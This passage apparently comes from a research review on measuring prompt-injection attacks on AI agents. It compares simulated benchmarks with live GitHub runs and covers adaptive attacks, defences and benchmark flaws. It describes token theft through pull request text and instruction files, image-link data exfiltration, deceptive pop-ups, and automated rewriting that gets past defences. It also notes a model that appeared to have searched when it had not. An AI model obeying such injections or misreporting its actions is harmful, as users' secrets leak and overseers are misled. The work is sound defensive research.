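Isbarov and colleagues wrote ten attack tasks for the comparison. Six depend on something that exists only on a real runner, such as a saved token. Two attempt something the runner's restrictions block. The last two are controls, which a simulator should represent correctly. Pairing the ten tasks with five models and two user tasks gives 100 combinations. The researchers kept the 69 that worked with all three simulators and had a matching live result, and call each of these a channel.

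The simulators came from AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ToolEmu, three benchmarks for agents that use tools. Each simulator ran every channel five times and returned the same verdict each time.

| Simulator | Success in both (true positives) | Success only in simulation (false positives) | Success only live (false negatives) | Failure in both (true negatives) | Agreement with live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
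| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 10 | 47 | 73.9% |
| InjecAgent | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 | 79.7% |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 | 79.7% |

AgentDojo missed 71.4% of the attacks that worked (10 of 14) and raised a false alarm on 14.5% of those that failed (8 of 55). The first figure is imprecise because only 14 attacks worked, and its 95% confidence interval runs from 45% to 88%.

The simulator missed attacks because it lacked state that exists on the runner, the real machine that runs the workflow. When GitHub's standard software copies a project onto the runner, it also saves the access token there. If an injected instruction leads the agent to look for the token, the agent finds it and can post it in a comment. The simulated machine has no saved token, so the same command returns nothing and the simulator records a failed attack, even though the model followed the attacker's instruction in both cases.

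The false alarms occurred because the simulator also lacked the real runner's restrictions. A real runner hides some secrets from the commands an agent runs and blocks connections to outside servers. The simulator did neither, so attacks that a real runner would have stopped appeared to succeed.

GitHub's rules about who can start a workflow can also stop an attack. A language model asked for attack ideas proposed hiding instructions in the error log of a failed test. The attack worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. From an outsider's account, the workflow never started, so the agent never read the log. A simulated test that begins with the agent reading the log would have shown a serious vulnerability.

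### A nearly correct total

Attacks succeeded in 12 of 69 channels in AgentDojo's simulator, an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.4%, and in 14 of 69 on live GitHub, or 20.3%. *The Sim-to-Real Gap of Foundation Model Agents* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) defines the gap between simulation and reality as the simulated score minus the real one, which here is −2.9 percentage points. That gap is small, but just four channels succeeded in both settings. A developer who relied on the simulator would work on eight attacks that GitHub already blocks and miss ten that work.

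Picking 12 of the 69 channels at random would catch 2.4 of the 14 working attacks on average, and four or more about one time in five. The simulator's four correct detections are therefore weak evidence that it can distinguish working attacks from failed ones in this setting.

The formula for a judge that makes mistakes, TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α), also applies to a simulator, where α is the live ASR, TPR is 4/14 and FPR is 8/55. If these error rates stayed the same, a tenfold rise in live ASR from 5% to 50% would raise the simulated ASR only from about 15% to about 22%.

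The agreement rate is also misleading because most attacks failed on GitHub. A program that always printed "attack failed" would score 79.7%, the same as InjecAgent and ToolEmu. Both agreed with the live result more often than AgentDojo did, yet they detected none of the attacks that succeeded live. If attacks had succeeded live on half the channels and the error rates had stayed the same, AgentDojo would have scored 57% and the other two 50%.

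### How far the result generalises

The choice of tasks largely determined these errors. In the six tasks that need a real runner, the simulated command tool returned nothing or an error, so no simulator could record a success. The two blocked tasks always failed on GitHub. If the controls behaved as Isbarov and colleagues describe, AgentDojo's four correct detections all came from the controls, its ten misses from the tasks that need a real runner, and its eight false alarms from the blocked tasks.

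The total was nearly right because ten misses roughly cancelled eight false alarms. With more blocked tasks in the set, the simulator would have inflated the ASR, and with fewer it would have deflated it further. The false alarm rate of 14.5% also depends on the share of blocked tasks. The two blocked tasks, tested across five models and two user tasks, account for at most 20 channels, so eight false alarms mean AgentDojo was wrong on at least 40% of the channels where restrictions decided the outcome.

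Missing state can't explain everything that InjecAgent and ToolEmu missed. They also missed the four successful attacks that AgentDojo detected, which seem to come from tasks that any of the three should have been able to represent. The cause may be how the researchers adapted the tasks or the attack text to each simulator. ToolEmu has found real problems elsewhere. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of the failures ToolEmu identified, its developers validated 68.8% as real-world risks. That figure measures how often ToolEmu's warnings were right, but not how many problems it missed.

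None of the three benchmarks was designed to imitate a GitHub runner, and Isbarov and colleagues limit their claim to these three simulators in this setting. They expect that a simulator with the runner's state added would come closer to the live results. The comparison is still useful to anyone applying a general benchmark score to an agent in a workflow, because it shows that the score can be wrong about individual attacks in both directions.

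Leaving the saved token out of a simulator also affects tests of defences. One defence, a one-line setting, stops GitHub's software from leaving the token on the runner. In a separate live experiment, this setting reduced successful attacks from nine out of nine to six, and the agent still completed all five ordinary review tasks. In a simulator without the token, the setting would make no difference, and a developer might conclude that it was useless.

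Live runs also have static conditions. The researchers tested only repositories where the agent starts without a maintainer's approval. Where approval is required, a maintainer can block every one of these attacks by withholding it. The researchers also changed Google's workflow from its default trigger to one that gives the agent access to the repository's secrets, an option Google documents with a security warning. One of the thefts they demonstrated requires that change.

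Even the choice of live platform can reverse a result. The team tried to steal a token from a Claude agent by putting instructions in a pull request description. The attack failed in all five runs on GitHub and all five on GitLab, but worked in all five on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. Five failures in five runs are compatible with a true success rate of up to 43%, so a failed live attack is weaker evidence of safety than it may seem.

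### How the agent's software labels a message

Some results depend on the software around the model, which a simulator may replace with something simpler. Many coding agents read a file of project instructions before they start work and treat it as coming from the project's owner, but an attacker can add such a file to a pull request. On three Gemini models, a request to reveal Google's access key failed in every run when it was in the pull request's description and succeeded in every run when it was in the instruction file.

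Attack success still depends on the model. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both file attacks tried on them, while both attacks succeeded against the other seven models. A test that delivers every injection in the same part of the prompt would not show how the delivery route affects success, and could make a model look safer than the finished agent is.

*LivePI*, the benchmark with real email, chat and wallet accounts, found a similar weakness in group chats. All 15 attacks sent as group messages succeeded on all five models. Zhao and colleagues inspected the agent's software and found that it labelled a stranger's group message the same way as a message from the owner. It labelled emails and web pages as tool results, and attacks through those channels succeeded much less often.

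The 15 group-message cases have a large effect on the overall rates. Claude Opus 4.6 had the lowest ASR in *LivePI*, at 10.7% (18 of 169 cases), and 15 of those 18 successes were group messages. Without the group-message cases, its ASR would be 1.9% (3 of 154), and Gemini 3.1 Pro's would fall from 29.6% to 22.7%. The lower figures are more relevant to someone whose agent never joins a group chat.

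Zhao and colleagues did not run the same cases in a simulator, so *LivePI* can't show how far simulation would have changed the attack success rate. A simulator that used the same agent software, with its real message labels, might have reproduced the group chat result without connecting to WhatsApp. Live accounts matter more for checking the final outcome, such as whether an email was delivered.

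### Coding agents rebuilt from leaked instructions

*QueryIPI* (Xie, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared simulated agents with real ones. It studied five commercial coding assistants: Cursor, Copilot, Cline, Trae and Windsurf. The attacker adds a tool with instructions hidden in its description, which the agent reads along with the descriptions of its other tools. The attack succeeds if the agent runs a harmful command, whatever the user asked for.

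The real assistants are hard to test automatically because people operate them through a graphical interface. Xie and colleagues therefore built simulated versions from the assistants' leaked instructions and tool lists, with Claude 4 Sonnet as the model. They tested each simulated assistant on 100 combinations of a harmful command and a user request, then tried the attacks on the real products.

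| Attack | Average ASR on simulated assistants | Average ASR on real assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Optimised on the simulated assistants | 87% | 50.4% |
| Written by hand in earlier work | 50% | 2% |

Simulation inflated the ASR of both attacks, but by very different amounts. On the real assistants, the optimised attack's ASR was about two-fifths lower, while the handwritten attack lost nearly all of its success, falling from 78% to 1% on Copilot. As with image patches on rearranged pages, no single correction factor would work for both attacks.

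Xie and colleagues attribute the drop in the optimised attack's success rate to the companies' undisclosed defences and to a general gap between simulation and reality. They say the handwritten attack did badly because they allowed it only one of its two usual routes. That restriction also applied in simulation, where the attack scored 50%, so the restriction can't explain the fall to 2%.

At least two other differences could have contributed. The researchers optimised their attack against the same simulated assistants on which they measured the 87% ASR, which favours the simulated score even though the user requests were new. Some of the real assistants may also have run on models other than Claude. When the researchers replaced Claude in the simulated assistants with GPT-5, Grok-4 or Gemini 2.5 Pro, the average ASR fell to 26%, so part of the drop could be due to the model rather than the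 simulated tools.

A 50.4% success rate is still high for attacks on commercial products. The simulation overstated how often the optimised attack worked, but it also helped the attackers find a working attack.

Simulated web pages can also overstate how often an agent completes its tasks. *AdvSim2Real* (Hashmi, Ranjan et al., 2026) tested a small web agent on 150 form-filling tasks without an attacker, first on pages that a language model generated in response to each action and then in a real browser. A language model judged 74.9% of the simulated runs successful, while a strict check of the submitted forms passed only 25.6% of the browser runs.

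The two scoring methods differ, so the gap does not precisely measure the simulator's error. Part of the gap comes from badly formed actions, which the simulator accepted and the browser rejected. An agent that can finish more tasks in a simulator can probably complete more attacks there too, which would inflate the attack success rate. Hashmi and colleagues trained the agent to resist injections and report that its resistance improved, but they measured this only on simulated pages.

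Some researchers simulate the model instead of its surroundings. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (2026) studied attacks hidden in logs that a language model reads for a security team. It compared GPT-4o-mini with a simple program whose responses were based on earlier research on prompt injection. The program predicted that a blunt order to ignore previous instructions would succeed 92% of the time, but the success rate against GPT-4o-mini was 0%. The program had preserved a weakness of older models, so its error would probably grow with each new model release.

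### Can agent security be studied in simulation?

Some security researchers go further than the GitInject paper and argue that simulation is the wrong way to study agent security. An attack on a workflow succeeds only if the attacker can start the workflow, get text in front of the agent, and deceive the model, and if the agent has enough access to do damage. A typical simulator tests mainly whether the text deceives the model. Many published attacks would fail on one of the other conditions, so a high simulated ASR is weak evidence of how secure a complete system is.

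The second half of the argument is that simulated tests miss attacks nobody thought to simulate. In 2023, researchers showed that an injection could make a chatbot write an image link whose web address contained private data from the conversation. The chat application fetched the image automatically, which sent the data to the attacker. The attack exploited how the application displayed images, a step that no benchmark of the time included. On this view, researchers should publish fully reproducible reports of attacks on real systems, including failed attempts and what stopped them, instead of benchmark percentages.

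The argument is convincing about complete systems, but it doesn't show that simulation is useless for research. A report of one working attack proves that a weakness exists, but it doesn't show how often the attack succeeds or whether one model is more vulnerable than another. Simulated benchmarks can test every model on the same cases. However, when Li and colleagues ran 12 models on four agent safety benchmarks, they found no evidence that the rankings agreed. Some disagreement was to be expected because the benchmarks covered different kinds of risk, but a model's good rank on one benchmark is a poor reason to expect that it will do well on the others.

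Simulators can also improve. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) drew on about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using a coding agent. The researchers replayed each session up to a certain point, then let a newer model continue while a language model generated the tools' replies. Another model compared the real and simulated continuations and had to pick the real one. At first, it chose the simulated one in only 11.6% of cases.

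The researchers then gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool replies and read-only access to network services. The share rose to 49.5%, almost exactly what guessing would produce. Some of these additions make the system less of a simulation because it runs many commands on the real code.

This result only partly addresses the objection. Williams and colleagues measured whether the replies looked real, but the outcome of an attack can depend on one saved token or one blocked connection. They also studied a model's own misbehaviour, with no outside attacker. In their separate work on ordinary ChatGPT conversations, the largest errors came mostly from differences between the simulated and real environments. For one behaviour, using a web search tool as a calculator while appearing to have searched, they predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000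 responses and later found 35.2.

A live test of an unreleased model could cause the harm it is meant to predict. GitInject avoids most of this danger by using temporary repositories that belong to the researchers, but a company can't easily make a disposable copy of everything its employees' agents can access.

Isbarov and colleagues use simulation themselves. A live run takes one to two minutes, so they first reconstruct the prompt that a workflow would send and try attack texts directly on the model, which takes under five seconds per attempt. They confirm promising attacks with live runs. This is a sensible way to remove false alarms, but it can't reveal attacks that the simulation wrongly dismissed.

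To find attacks that a simulator misses, testers also have to run some of the apparent failures live. In the GitInject comparison, AgentDojo's simulator predicted that attacks would fail in 57 channels, but attacks through 10 of those channels succeeded on GitHub. Testing a random 10 of the 57 channels live would have had an 88% chance of exposing at least one missed attack.

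## AgentDojo: fixed tasks and fixed attack texts

The GitHub comparison used AgentDojo as a stand-in for one particular platform, but researchers mostly use it to compare models and defences. For these comparisons, the users' tasks and the attacker's text, which are also static, matter more than the simulated tools. When researchers changed only the text, the measured attack success rate (ASR) for two defences rose from as low as 1% to over 95%. Others changed the tasks and found that some defences block attacks largely by preventing the agent from doing its work.

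### How AgentDojo works

Debenedetti and colleagues built four simulated settings: an office suite with email, calendar and files, the chat service Slack, a travel agency and a bank. The tools are ordinary code that reads and changes stored data, so the agent's actions affect what it finds later. In one banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill saved in a file, while the attacker wants it to send money to a different account. The attacker's text goes into data that the agent has to read to do the user's task.

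AgentDojo (Debenedetti et al.) pairs every user task in a setting with every attacker goal in that setting. After each run, one short program checks whether the agent did the user's task, and another checks whether it met the attacker's goal. Both programs inspect the stored data, so a persuasive injection can't bias the scoring.

| Setting | User tasks | Attacker goals | Test cases |
|---|---|---|---|
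| Office suite | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

A later version of AgentDojo has 949 cases, 320 more than the original. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) counts 560 cases in the office suite, so all the added cases are there and the suite's share has grown from 38% to 59%. This affects the overall ASR. One attack in the paper succeeded in 75.2% of office cases and 96.9% of the others, for an overall ASR of 84.1%. With the original mix of cases, the same two rates would give about 89%.

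The usual attack text is a message telling the agent to carry out the attacker's task before the user's. In 2024, AgentDojo's attacks succeeded in less than 25% of cases against the best-performing agents, and in 8% when a separate detector screened what the agent read. Debenedetti and colleagues meant these texts to be only part of the test, and made it possible to add a new attack by writing a single function. But the built-in message is still a common default, even in work that criticises existing benchmarks, such as *AgentDyn*.

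### Letting the attacker rewrite the text

In CAISI's January 2025 tests, new attack texts raised the ASR from 11% to 81%. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, the testers used AgentDojo's default cases and some they had built themselves. Repeated attempts also raised the ASR, so an experiment that tries a fixed text once but allows an adaptive attacker hundreds of tries measures the combined effect of better texts and more tries.

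In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, most of which had attack success rates near zero in their original evaluations. Their adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12. Some of these defences protect chatbots from their own users rather than protecting agents from strangers. The defences tested on AgentDojo include two that change only the prompt. Spotlighting marks the text that tools return so that the model can distinguish it from instructions, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after that text. AgentDojo's fixed attacks had success rates as low as 1% against these two defences.

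The adaptive attack used a language model to propose new versions of an attack text, tried them on the defended agent, kept the best and repeated the process. It succeeded more than 95% of the time against both defences. In a separate competition, over 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. One common trick was to present the attacker's task as a step needed to complete the user's. Repeating the user's request does little against this trick, because the agent already treats the attacker's task as part of that request.

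Nasr and colleagues tested whether each defence could be broken, so they gave the attacker ample computing power and chose the method most likely to work. Their 95% success rate is a reasonable estimate of what a well-resourced attacker can achieve, but it would greatly overstate the success of someone who posts one untested message and hopes an agent reads it.

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li et al., 2026) studies an attacker between these extremes, who doesn't know which model or defence the agent uses and sees only how often a text succeeds. The attacker uses a language model to guess from the scores so far why some texts did better and to write a new one, within a small number of tries. *AutoDojo* scores each text on several user requests that lead the agent to the same content, because a real attacker plants one text without knowing what users will ask.

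Five of the ten defences kept the fixed attack's ASR close to zero on a GPT-4o-mini agent. AutoDojo found attacks that worked against all of them except Progent, which restricts the tools an agent may call and so doesn't depend on recognising the attacker's text. ASR against PIGuard, a classifier trained to recognise injections, rose from 0% to 28.0%.

*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) similarly compares the most successful fixed attack with the most successful adaptive attack on each of seven defences. The average ASR across defences rose from 21.7% with fixed attacks to 41.8% with adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, a small open model, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

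These averages come from different sets of cases. The researchers ran the fixed attacks on 420 cases, but adaptive attacks required so many more resources that they ran those on only 40, chosen because they were vulnerable. If the fixed attacks would have succeeded in 35% of those 40, rewriting the attacks would account for only about 7 points of the 20-point difference.

The results for the strongest defences are harder to explain this way. Three defences with low fixed-attack rates reached adaptive rates of up to 50%. A defence with a fixed-attack ASR of 2%, for example, fails in about eight of the 420 cases. Even if all eight were among the 40, its fixed-attack ASR on those 40 would be only 20%.

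He and colleagues say the weakness arises because most of the defences check whether text looks like an injection, and an attacker can change how it looks while keeping the same goal. A defence could instead check whether the agent's next action serves the user's request, which the attacker can't edit.

### Better texts or more tries

The *AutoPI* results for one model, Qwen3.6-35B, show the effects of better attack text and more tries separately. AgentDojo's built-in message succeeded in 10.4% of cases. Climbing the Hill, which uses a language model trained to write injections, succeeded in 42.6% of cases on its first try and 84.1% within 41 tries. The better text therefore added about 32 percentage points, and allowing 40 more tries added about 42.

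Adaptation made almost no difference on Claude Haiku 5.5. The built-in message worked in 4 of 97 cases, and the best adaptive attacker succeeded in 6. Some adaptive attackers had hundreds of tries per case. All the adaptive attackers were automated, so the result doesn't show that a skilled person would also fail.

An experiment on an earlier Haiku model shows how much measured attack success can depend on the attacker. In *Render Before Reading*, Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026) first tried seven fixed texts on 130 AgentDojo cases and counted a case as broken if any text worked. They then pooled attacks from two automated methods and seven paid experts for up to 45 banking cases, and tried every attack on every model. The experts' 144 hours of work cost about $20,000. The table gives the results without any added defence.

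| Model | Seven fixed texts | Pooled adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.0% | 14.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.8% | 19.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.5% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 29.2% | 83.3% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 50.8% | 77.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 90.0% | 100.0% |

On the fixed texts, Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 differ by one case out of 130. Against the pooled attacks, Haiku was about five times as vulnerable as GPT-5.5. The two columns cover different cases, so the rise for any one model is hard to interpret, but the difference in cases can't explain why the gap between the two models grew so much.

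In a smaller comparison on one set of banking and office cases, Zhang and colleagues also used an automated method to learn a short ending for each of three fixed attack texts. The ASR rose from 45.6% to 97.8% on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, but only from 2.2% to 5.6% on Haiku 4.5. A tester who used only this method would have reported an adaptive ASR and concluded that Haiku was fairly safe. An adaptive ASR is therefore hard to interpret without a description of the attacker and the number of tries.

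### Adaptive attacks on web agents

*Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection* (Zhang, Zhong and colleagues, November 2026) applied the same idea to pop-ups. Its 360 attack pages contained ordinary-looking requests, such as signing in again or passing a security check. The harmful destination was in the page's code and didn't appear in a screenshot. A language model then revised each pop-up for up to ten rounds, using feedback from the defence.

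They recorded whether the agent went to the attacker's page, whether it did anything there, and whether it completed the harmful action, such as downloading a file. For agents that see only screenshots, the adaptive attacks got the agent to complete the harmful action in 91.87% of cases on average across ten defence set-ups. For agents that also receive a list of the page's elements, the average was 91.99% across 11 set-ups.

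Each page in this test is a screenshot of a real site with a working pop-up on top, so it can't respond as a live site would, and the agent may have little else to click. On a live site, the agent could close the pop-up and continue with the user's task, which would probably lower the ASR. The attacker also has more information than most real attackers would, because it knows how each defence works and can read the explanations that some defences give.

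Rewriting an attack can also make it less effective. *AgentCanary* (2026), a benchmark in which agents use real tools on prepared inboxes, web pages and accounts, compared single attempts with repeated rewriting and found that the rewritten attacks sometimes made agents more cautious. In *Indirect Prompt Injections*, Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues (2025) found that InjecAgent's "enhanced" attacks did worse than its basic ones, probably because they looked too obviously malicious. An adaptive attacker can drop a version that fails, but a tester who replaces an old fixed text with a more forceful one may measure a lower ASR and mistake the drop for better security.

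*AgentCanary* (Li, Wang and colleagues) separately scores whether the outcome was safe, whether the agent recognised the attack and whether it finished the user's task. Agents often reached a safe outcome without noticing the attack. AgentDojo's security check would count such a run as a failed attack, just as if the agent had spotted the injection and rejected it. The difference matters for predicting whether a rewritten attack would succeed, because an agent that was lucky or distracted has shown no ability to resist.

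### Tasks that reward ignoring everything

AgentDojo's user tasks are also fixed, and most of them suit a defence that forbids the agent from changing its plan. For example, an agent asked to pay a bill saved in a named file can plan both steps, opening the file and sending the money, before it reads anything. *AgentDyn* finds that only 6 of the 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after seeing new information, so forbidding changes would make the agent fail at most about 6% of the tasks.

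A defence that makes the agent ignore every instruction in outside text also lowers its task score only slightly, because AgentDojo contains few harmless instructions. Real websites often contain them, such as an instruction to log in before checkout.

*AgentDyn* has 60 tasks in shopping, GitHub and everyday life, paired with attacker goals to make 560 cases. Every task needs replanning and contains at least one instruction that the agent must follow to finish. The tasks average 7.1 steps, compared with about 3.5 in AgentDojo. The table shows how defences that had done well on earlier benchmarks performed with GPT-4o.

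| Defence | How it works | Main problem on AgentDyn |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt Sandwiching, Spotlighting | Change how the prompt presents outside text | Attacks still succeed too often |
| PromptGuard2 | Classifies outside text as safe or unsafe | Attacks still succeed too often |
| ProtectAI, PIGuard | Classify outside text as safe or unsafe | The agent completes almost no user tasks |
| Tool Filter, CaMeL, DRIFT | Set a plan or choose tools before the agent reads outside text | The agent completes far fewer user tasks |
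| Progent | Restricts tool calls with a policy | The agent completes far fewer user tasks |

Progent was the defence that held up against AutoDojo's adaptive attacks, but on *AgentDyn* it struggled to write accurate rules for a larger set of tools. PIGuard did badly in both tests because it missed rewritten attacks and blocked instructions the agent needed. An ASR from AgentDojo's default test would not have shown any of these results.

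*AgentDyn* uses different tasks from AgentDojo but, by default, the same built-in attack message. The low attack success rates it reports against restrictive defences may therefore understate how often an attacker who rewrites the message would succeed. AutoDojo can run adaptive attacks on both AgentDojo's and AgentDyn's tasks.

The choice of tasks also affects the ASR because some requests are vaguer than others. Ma and colleagues divided user tasks into three groups. In the first, the user gives the action and all its details. In the second, the user names the action but the agent has to find the details, as with the bill. In the third, the user tells the agent to do whatever a message or document asks. Attacks succeeded far more often in the third group, where an injected instruction is hard to distinguish from what the user wanted. A benchmark of precise requests will therefore understate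 the ASR for people who give vague ones.

### Faults in the tests

Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that some AgentDojo injections overwrite content the user's task needs, so the agent fails that task even if it ignores the attacker. This doesn't change the ASR, but it makes agents look less useful under attack than they are, and a developer could wrongly blame the defence for a flaw in the benchmark.

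Agent Security Bench, another common test, inflates the ASR because it counts any use of its "attack tools" as a successful attack, even though some of them do nothing harmful. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a simple defence in which a second language model removes suspicious instructions from tool outputs. With this defence, the ASR on the benchmark was still 16.33%, which they attribute to the harmless tools.

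On AgentDojo, the same defence cut the ASR from 57.69% to zero with GPT-4o, while the agent completed 69% of user tasks under attack, up from 50%. Bhagwatkar and colleagues took this as evidence that AgentDojo's attacks are too weak, rather than that they had solved prompt injection. They then built a stronger attack sequence that ends with a language model rewriting the text to get past the defence.

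The instructions a tester gives the agent can also produce a misleading ASR of zero. In the *Render Before Reading* tests, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an ASR of zero with AgentDojo's default instructions. Zhang and colleagues read the records and found that the agent often put off financial actions because the request lacked details. AgentDojo has no simulated user to supply them, so the agent never reached the point where it might have followed the attacker.

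They therefore told Haiku that it had enough information to act and should not ask for clarification. All the Haiku 4.5 results above used that instruction. The fixed texts still succeeded in only 1.5% of cases, so the agent's hesitation was not its only protection. But a developer who tells an agent to work without supervision also removes that hesitation, and should not rely on a score measured with the default instructions.

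### Thousands of attacks, a few strategies

Developers can respond to weak attacks by collecting many more. Automated tools can produce thousands of successful injections, which developers use to test agents and train them to resist. A large number of injections is impressive only if they differ in ways that affect the agent's behavior.

Suppose a tool discovers that an agent obeys any message claiming that the user's task is already finished. It can reword that message a thousand times, but a defence that blocks the claim itself will stop every version. Statisticians handle such groups of related results by calculating an effective number of independent tests:

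effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the total number of attacks, m is the number in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. If 7,132 attacks were split equally among ten strategies with a correlation of 0.5, they would give about as much information as 20 independent tests. The margin of error for an ASR near 50% would then be about 22 percentage points, compared with 1.2 points for 7,132 independent tests.

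The ten strategies and the correlation are invented, but the figure of 7,132 successful attacks is real. *PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, November 2026) ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B on the 560 *AgentDyn* cases. PISmith succeeded on 68.75% of the cases and produced 7,132 successful attacks, while RL-Hammer succeeded on 33.39% and produced 4,282. The researchers then trained one copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies against three attack methods that neither had seen.

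They repeated the experiment with Llama-3.1-8B and with both reinforcement learning, which rewards good outcomes, and supervised training, which copies recorded good behaviour. The table shows how often the most successful of the three unseen attack methods worked, out of 40 AgentDojo cases.

| Model and training method | Trained on RL-Hammer's attacks | Trained on PISmith's attacks |
|---|---|---|
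| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 | 19 |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 6 | 5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 | 11 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised | 6 | 8 |

PISmith's larger collection produced the weaker defence in three of the four comparisons, but in two of those three the difference was only one or two cases. On Llama, the collections were nearly the same size (1,783 and 1,671 attacks). As Zorz (2026) notes in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, the researchers chose the 40 cases because simple attacks had already broken them on the unprotected Qwen model. The results are good evidence that 2,850 extra attacks brought no clear benefit, but only weak evidence that they did harm.

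According to He and colleagues, the cause is repetition. Both tools have features meant to encourage variety, but these reward differences in wording, which a tool can produce by changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text. To measure strategies instead, the researchers used a language model to describe how each successful attack worked and grouped the descriptions into a catalogue. They then rated, from 0 to 1, how well the catalogue explained an unseen type of attack.

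On Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer's catalogue score levelled off at about 0.20, and PISmith's stopped improving early in the run. The researchers' own tool, which earns an extra reward for strategies not yet in the catalogue, reached about 0.60. Language models wrote and graded the descriptions, so the exact scores deserve some caution, but the results support the idea that the two older tools kept finding the same few strategies.

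*AutoPI* found a similar pattern by counting how many techniques from a published list of 34 appeared in each search's successful injections. Climbing the Hill broke about twice as many AgentDojo cases as *AutoPI*'s broad search, which tries every kind of technique on the list. But Climbing the Hill's successes used 21 of the techniques, compared with 31 for the broad search, and over 99% of its successes included a claim of authority. The broad search was designed around the same list, so this measure favours it. When *AutoPI* compared equal numbers of successes, the broad search's lead over the best rival tool shrank to about 23 techniques against 20.

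AgentDojo's default test is an extreme case of this repetition. Its one built-in message succeeded in 98 cases on Qwen3.6-35B. These successes are useful evidence that the message works across many tasks and goals, but they provide almost no evidence about the other ways an attacker might address the same agent.

### The case for fixed sets

Fixed attacks remain useful for regression testing, which checks that a change hasn't brought back an old fault. If a developer updates a filter and 30 attacks that used to fail now succeed, the filter is the likely cause. An adaptive search produces different texts each time, so a similar rise in successful attacks could come from a luckier search. Fixed sets are also practical to run after every change, whereas He and colleagues had the resources for adaptive attacks on only 40 cases.

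The argument for comparing models on a fixed set is weaker, because the same attack texts may work much better against some models than others. Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr (2026), in *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*, found that attacks optimised on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. A search aimed directly at GPT-5 succeeded about 5% of the time, which a fixed set collected from the small models would have missed.

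Other attacks transfer better. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15% to 50% of attacks from a large public competition also worked on other models. Even at 50%, half of the attacks that broke one model would fail on another, possibly for reasons unrelated to its general resistance. Zou argues that testing with fixed behaviours and fixed attacks gives developers a false sense of security.

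Fixed sets also become less useful for comparing models as developers train against familiar attacks. When most scores are close to zero, as they are for Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5 and Haiku 4.5, a ranking depends on one or two cases. A low ASR on an old set shows only that those particular texts don't work, but a high ASR is still clear evidence of a problem, because the attacker needs only a text that is already public.

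To compare models, testers can instead run a fresh adaptive attack on each one with the same budget. Damianakis and Psounis matched budgets when comparing attack methods, setting the number of tries so that each method used the same amount of computing, including any training. Equal numbers of tries would have been misleading, since the method that used the most computing per try used more than 20 times as much as the one that used the least. Repeating each attack search would also show how much of a difference between two models comes from luck.

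## Known injections replayed against current agents

Researchers wrote AgentDojo's attack texts, which may differ from the instructions people plant on real websites. One 2026 study collected injections that a working browser agent had encountered on live sites and replayed them against seven models. The original texts succeeded in at most 4% of tasks, but an automated attacker that revised them succeeded in 31% to 95%. Another 2026 study rewrote published browser attacks by hand, and nearly all of them failed on two newer models.

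A low success rate for a known attack may mean that agents have improved, or only that models now recognise the old wording.

### From live pages to a test set

Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *BrowseSafe++*, started with pages that a browser agent had read for its users between September 2025 and September 2026. They kept about 603,000 pages that the agent's existing injection classifier had flagged, and added up to 3,000 pages a day that matched one of 25 suspicious text patterns. Removing duplicates left almost 1.1 million pages. Three language models then judged each page twice, and the 58,036 pages (5.3%) that got at least four of the six votes advanced to the next stage.

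These pages could contain private information, so a language model replaced the names, brands and addresses and wrote new text for the rest of the page. It left the injection unchanged. Further checks reduced the set to 32,187 pages, and the researchers added 6,488 from an earlier benchmark. They gave every page a user task and an attacker goal.

The injections from live sites are therefore real, but the pages around them are largely invented. The selection also favours injections that are easy to detect, because the classifier or a text pattern had to flag each one and at least two of the three models had to recognise it. Leaving out the injections that escaped these checks probably makes the measured attack success rate (ASR) lower than it would be for all the injections the agent met.

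### Original and revised texts

For the attack tests, Chen and colleagues sampled 1,024 tasks and ran each in a sandbox, a closed test environment with its own files, messages, tools and made-up private data. They tried the original injection first. If it failed, one language model examined the record of the run and another revised the injection's wording, format or position. This continued until an attempt succeeded or the attacker had used 64 tries. They call this method BrowseSafe-Adapt.

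The last two columns split the revised attacks by goal. The attacker meets an answer-only goal by changing what the agent tells the user. A state-changing goal requires the agent to do something in the sandbox, such as send a message or alter a file.

| Model | Original text, one try | Revised, up to 64 tries | State-changing goals | Answer-only goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 2.05% | 30.66% | 7.90% | 40.57% |
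| GPT-5.5 | 0.49% | 65.23% | 28.52% | 81.43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.59% | 78.81% | 59.45% | 86.00% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.93% | 92.87% | 83.51% | 96.86% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 4.00% | 93.55% | 82.13% | 98.00% |
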